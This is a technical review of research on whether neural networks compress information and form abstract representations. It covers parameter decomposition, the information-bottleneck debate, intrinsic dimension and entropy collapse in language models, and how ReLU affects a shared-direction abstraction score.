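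Some boundaries between parts come directly from the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that one rank-one part sometimes served two unrelated computations, and the original penalty gave no reason to separate them. They added a second penalty, which is larger for one part needed half of the time than for two parts each needed a quarter of the time. This is a sensible way to split such mixtures, but they say they aren't confident that it is the best one. Computations that run on every token are even harder to separate. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* conceded that the method would struggle to separate several of them in the same layer, because every input needs all of them.

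The method looks for a short list of the weights that the network uses on an input, but not for a short account of what the network computes with them. Even a few parts can interact in complicated ways when their outputs meet at a non-linear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and say that a principled measure of a part's computational simplicity is still an open problem.

Editing the parts tests a decomposition in a way that its training objective doesn't. In the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the weights behind two lines of Python that the model had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They picked two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the directions the parts write to. The edited models completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while their predictions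 on most other text hardly changed. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that such short memorised phrases are an easy target. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one part by hand so that their model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

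## Compression measured in ordinary trained networks

Most networks train without a sparsity penalty. If compression and abstraction are linked, they should also appear together in these networks, either as training goes on or from one layer to the next. Researchers can check this without building anything new, but such measurements show only correlation, and a third factor, such as the size of the starting weights, may cause both. Yang and colleagues found that smaller starting weights let a network reach a higher abstraction score during training, and Manning-Coe and colleagues found that, under some training settings, smaller starting weights also made networks more compressible.

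### Fitting first, forgetting later

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, made the best-known claim of this kind. It rests on mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If *X* is the input, *T* the layer's representation and *Y* the label, the ideal layer minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

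so it keeps what helps to predict the label and as little else as possible. This trade-off is known as the information bottleneck.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to give yes-or-no answers about 4,096 equally likely patterns. A layer that keeps all the patterns distinct carries 12 bits about the input, while the label needs at most one. During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further epochs, they lost information about the input, even though training used no L1 penalty or weight decay. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of training, in which each step uses a random batch of examples. Once the error is small, the random part of each step dominates, and they argued that the resulting drift erases details the label doesn't need. They believed this was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

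Even in their own results, compression wasn't always good. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

### One neuron and thirty bins

In a network without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is generally infinite, because two activations can differ in any decimal place. To get a finite estimate, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed that such estimates depend strongly on the choice of bins.

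The original networks used tanh, an activation function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In a simple example, a single tanh neuron receives an input drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, multiplies it by a weight, and then applies tanh.

| Weight | Where the activations fall | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins near zero | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | Spread over all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
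| 100 | Nearly all in the two end bins | 1.2 bits |

As training increases the weight, the measured information rises and then falls, even though one could still work out the exact input from the neuron's exact activation at any of these weights. ReLU has no upper limit, so large activations don't pile up in a top bin, and the measured information keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues likewise found that full networks compressed with tanh but not with ReLU, on both the original task and handwritten digits.

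"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) found little connection between compression and generalisation. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used the whole dataset, so the randomness of sampling batches did not cause the compression.

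Another experiment gives the original idea some support. A linear network received 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The layer's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, although its total information about the input showed no compression phase. The network dropped irrelevant detail while it was still fitting the data, which a measurement of total information alone would have missed.

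### Where the dispute stands

Later experiments gave mixed results. According to *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), some ReLU networks compress and others don't, depending on their starting weights, and the average over 50 sets of starting weights shows no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided the estimation problem by running networks at such low numerical precision that the bins were part of the network. The tanh networks compressed only in their last hidden layer, and the ReLU networks did not compress in any hidden layer.

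Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) found in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the bins had been measuring clustering. As training proceeds, the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together, so more of them share a bin. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) builds on the same geometry and proves that the spread within each class limits how much superfluous information a layer can hold. This clustering drops detail, but it needn't produce shared directions. Red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles could form four tight clusters and still have an abstraction score of 0.

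In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control the error on new data. Since it is only one way, networks that generalise without compressing don't contradict the theorem. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the measure, so that compression phases appear in many cases where the standard measure shows none.

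In the largest test so far, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information the representations in OLMo2, a family of open language models, carry about the current token and the next one. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, information about the next token rose first, then information about the current token fell slowly for most of training. The 1-billion-parameter version completed only the first phase.

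Across 47 models from various developers, they divided each model's information about the next token by its information about the current one. This ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, so models that carried less surplus information tended to perform better, but a better training recipe could raise both the ratio and the scores. Their estimator is a softened form of binning that assigns each representation to random reference directions based on its closeness to them. Saxe and colleagues' objection still applies, because the model itself doesn't blur its representations this way. The paper calls the models optimally compressed relative to a simple bound, but a footnote explains that this bound is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck limit.

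In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine standard image classifiers. In seven of them, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers that read more than one pixel position at a time. The best predictor of a layer's loss was the number of dimensions its input actually occupied relative to its number of output channels. When a layer had enough channels, almost all of its input could be recovered, however deep the layer was. When they replaced each layer's weights with random ones, recoverability rose in some networks and fell in others. Much of the compression in these classifiers therefore comes from layer widths that engineers chose.

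### Counting dimensions by counting neighbours

A layer's representations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A wire bent around a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

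One can estimate the number of dimensions a set of points occupies from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly along a wire, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a sheet, it quadruples the number. So the twentieth-nearest neighbour is about 2 times as far away as the tenth on a wire, 1.41 times as far on a sheet, and 1.07 times as far in a ten-dimensional space.

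Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a method of this kind to five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They fed in tens of thousands of 20-token passages and recorded the representation of the last token, because only that token can reflect the whole passage. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten in every layer, so by this measure the representations were heavily compressed throughout. In four models, though, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

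The most abstract processing coincided with this peak. Approaching the peak, small classifiers became worse at telling how long a passage was or which words it contained, but better at telling whether its words were in a proper order and whether it made sense. Accuracy on these last two tasks reached or came close to its maximum within the peak, where accuracy on sentiment and toxicity also levelled off. The study uses "abstract" to mean concerned with grammar and meaning rather than surface form, so its results don't show whether a concept has the same direction in every context.

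The peak depends on learning and on meaningful text. It was absent in untrained models, and shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better (correlation 0.65 across combinations of model and text collection). The height of the peak was less strongly related to prediction, and that relationship could be due to chance. Cheng and Antonello (2024) found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that the layers with higher intrinsic dimension also tended to best predict people's brain responses to language.

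These findings count against the idea that a layer becomes abstract by using fewer dimensions, but they don't refute it, because nobody in these studies changed the dimension to see what happened. Cheng and colleagues call for that experiment. They also point out that earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues found that semantic information gathered where the dimension was falling, possibly because that study averaged over all the tokens in a sequence.

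### The same layers, collapsed

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report dramatic compression in the middle layers, which looks like the opposite result. They also studied Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, and the layers in the two studies overlap.

Their measure takes all the tokens of one text and finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the combined squared length of their representations. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of that total along each direction, the entropy is

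*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*

Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly all the variance in the representations. In the middle layers, entropy falls close to zero because of a single token, the marker usually placed at the start of every text. In those layers, its representation grows to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the other tokens' representations.

If a text has 101 tokens whose representations all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. If the first representation becomes 1,000 times longer, its direction accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length. The entropy falls to 0.002 bits, which indicates an almost complete collapse even though the other 100 representations haven't changed.

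Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one representation with a very large norm must lower the entropy in this way, then tested this in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the opening marker. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

Both findings can therefore hold in the same layer. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many different texts, so the opening marker never entered their data. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the tokens within one text, where the marker outweighs everything else. The marker also comes before the rest of the text and can't depend on it, so its enormous activation is the same for every text and carries no information about any of them. (The estimator that Conklin and colleagues used would hardly register it, because it first scales every representation to the same length.)

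Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that simple classifiers work best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through a model, and they suggest that compression helps by discarding irrelevant information. Those layers largely overlap with Cheng and colleagues' high-dimensional ones, so either compression or high dimensionality could explain the result. In the DNA model studied in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), the number of directions in effective use peaked at layers 9 and 10 and collapsed at layer 11, and the researchers judged layer 10 best for transfer to other tasks. This hints that high dimensionality is the better explanation, but it is only one model, and numerical stability was among the reasons for choosing layer 10. The ablation would be a more direct test, because removing the huge activation should make the classifiers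 worse if compression helps them.

### Compression of parameters and of states

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, distinguish two things that a network might compress during training: its changing activity and the settings it was built with. Their network contains a "reservoir" of 500 units that feed their activity back to one another through fixed random connections. Training adjusts only a linear layer that reduces the 500 activations to ten numbers. A readout uses these numbers to predict the next input in a sequence produced by a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz equations.

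For compression of states, let *V* be the learned representation (the three main directions of the ten numbers) and *Xᵢ* the activity of unit *i*. The measure is

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*Xᵢ* now; *V* next)

Ψ rises when the representation predicts its own future better than the separate units do. The sum over units counts the information they share repeatedly, and a correction for pairs of units removes only some of this repetition. With 500 units, Ψ therefore stayed negative throughout, so only its changes are informative.

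Compression of parameters concerns a group of networks whose reservoirs have different settings θ, such as how strongly the input drives the units. The measure is

Λ = 1 − *I*(θ; *F*(*V*)) / *I*(θ; *F*(*X*))

*F*(*X*) summarises the reservoir's activity, and *F*(*V*) measures how much information the representation contains about the true state of the chaotic system. If the activity contains 2 bits of information about the settings and the representation's summary contains 0.44, Λ is 0.78. At a Λ of 1, that summary would contain no information about a network's settings.

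Λ began rising at the start of training, going from about 0.78 to 0.96, and was halfway through that rise by about epoch 8. Ψ first fell, reached its minimum by about epoch 10, and was halfway through its subsequent rise by about epoch 40. The gap of about 32 epochs that Rajpal and Goodman report is the time between these halfway points, but the two rises began closer together than that.

Some control networks had to predict targets in scrambled order and others targets from a different sequence, so neither group could learn how the input develops over time.

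| Training target | Parameter compression Λ | State compression Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| The true next input | Rises to 0.96 | Falls, then rises |
| Scrambled order | Rises to about 0.85, then levels off | Falls and does not recover |
| Another sequence | Rises to about 0.85, then levels off | Falls and does not recover |

A little under half of the gain in Λ thus appeared without the task. Λ rises in the first ten epochs even when a network has no structure to discover in its data, so the early rise in a normal run does not by itself show that the network is discovering structure. Only the later changes depended on the real task.

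Λ measures how little the result depends on the weights, not how many there are. The reservoir never loses any weights, though the names can suggest otherwise. The experiment covers only one small design with a built-in bottleneck, so the order of events may be different in other networks.

### What sets the final abstraction score

Yang and colleagues derived the whole course of the abstraction score for networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their basic model has one linear hidden layer, and the data are the red and blue squares and circles. They divide the differences among the four groups into parts, including signal and noise. The signal separates squares from circles in the same way for both colours. The noise separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, so the shape direction differs between colours. If ν is the ratio of noise strength to signal strength,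 the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

This applies to the inputs, and also to the targets, meaning the outputs that the network is trained to produce. The hidden layer's score at the end of training is

*a* = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target))

If the targets are one number for shape and another for colour, ν_target is 0 and the final score is 1 regardless of the inputs. If each combination has its own label, as in the local code, the targets score 0 and the final score depends on the inputs.

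In deeper linear networks, the last hidden layer gets closer to the targets. These are the final scores that the theory gives:

| Inputs' score | Targets' score | One hidden layer | Four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Depth makes a network more abstract only if its targets are more abstract than its inputs. As predicted, among small image networks trained on Shapes3D, scores were higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

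The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula. The model has an L2 penalty on its output weights, but the strength of that penalty doesn't affect the final score. In this theory, then, abstraction comes from the network's inputs and required outputs, without any pressure to be small. The theory doesn't cover a penalty on the hidden weights, which is closer to the one-layer proposal.

If the data contain more signal than noise, the score typically rises above its final value during training and then falls back. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. A researcher who stopped training during this peak could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the network had settled into perfect abstraction.

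### What zeros do to a shared direction

Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks satisfying their assumptions, the zeros ReLU produces do not help a layer abstract, even though they might seem to help by removing whatever is irrelevant. For ReLU, its leaky variant and a smooth function similar to tanh, the score after the activation function equals the score before it multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so a positive score can stay the same or fall but cannot rise.

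An example with two neurons shows why. Shape is *s* (1 for squares, −1 for circles), colour is *c* (1 for red, −1 for blue), and the neurons compute *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*.

| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shape direction for red | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
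| Shape direction for blue | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Abstraction score | 1 | 0 |

After ReLU, one neuron detects red squares and the other detects blue squares. The layer is sparser and each neuron has a short description, but the layer no longer has a shared direction for shape.

To test this in real models, Yang and colleagues removed the activation function from one feed-forward layer at a time and measured the score just after it. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model, the score rose for all 18 concepts tested, each represented by 80 pairs of words such as "man" and "hombre". Classifiers trained in one context and tested in another did at least as well for 17 of the 18 concepts, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The proof doesn't cover GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that both models use, so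 these tests extend the result but don't confirm the theorem.

This counts against the idea that zeroing activations by itself makes a layer more abstract, but training for sparsity could still help. If the two neurons had computed *s* and *c* separately, ReLU would have left the score at 1, because each neuron would have switched off for one value of one property. The theorem assumes a very large number of neurons with randomly mixed directions, whereas a sparsity penalty can favour neurons that each handle one property, at least when the properties mostly appear separately. Any gain in abstraction would then come from how training arranged the weights, not from the zeros themselves.

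Zero activations seem to discard detail. Spiridonov and colleagues took layers with random weights and shifted each channel's threshold until the channel was active as often as in the trained network. This tended to make the layer's input harder to recover, even though the weights had not been trained to distinguish important details from unimportant ones.
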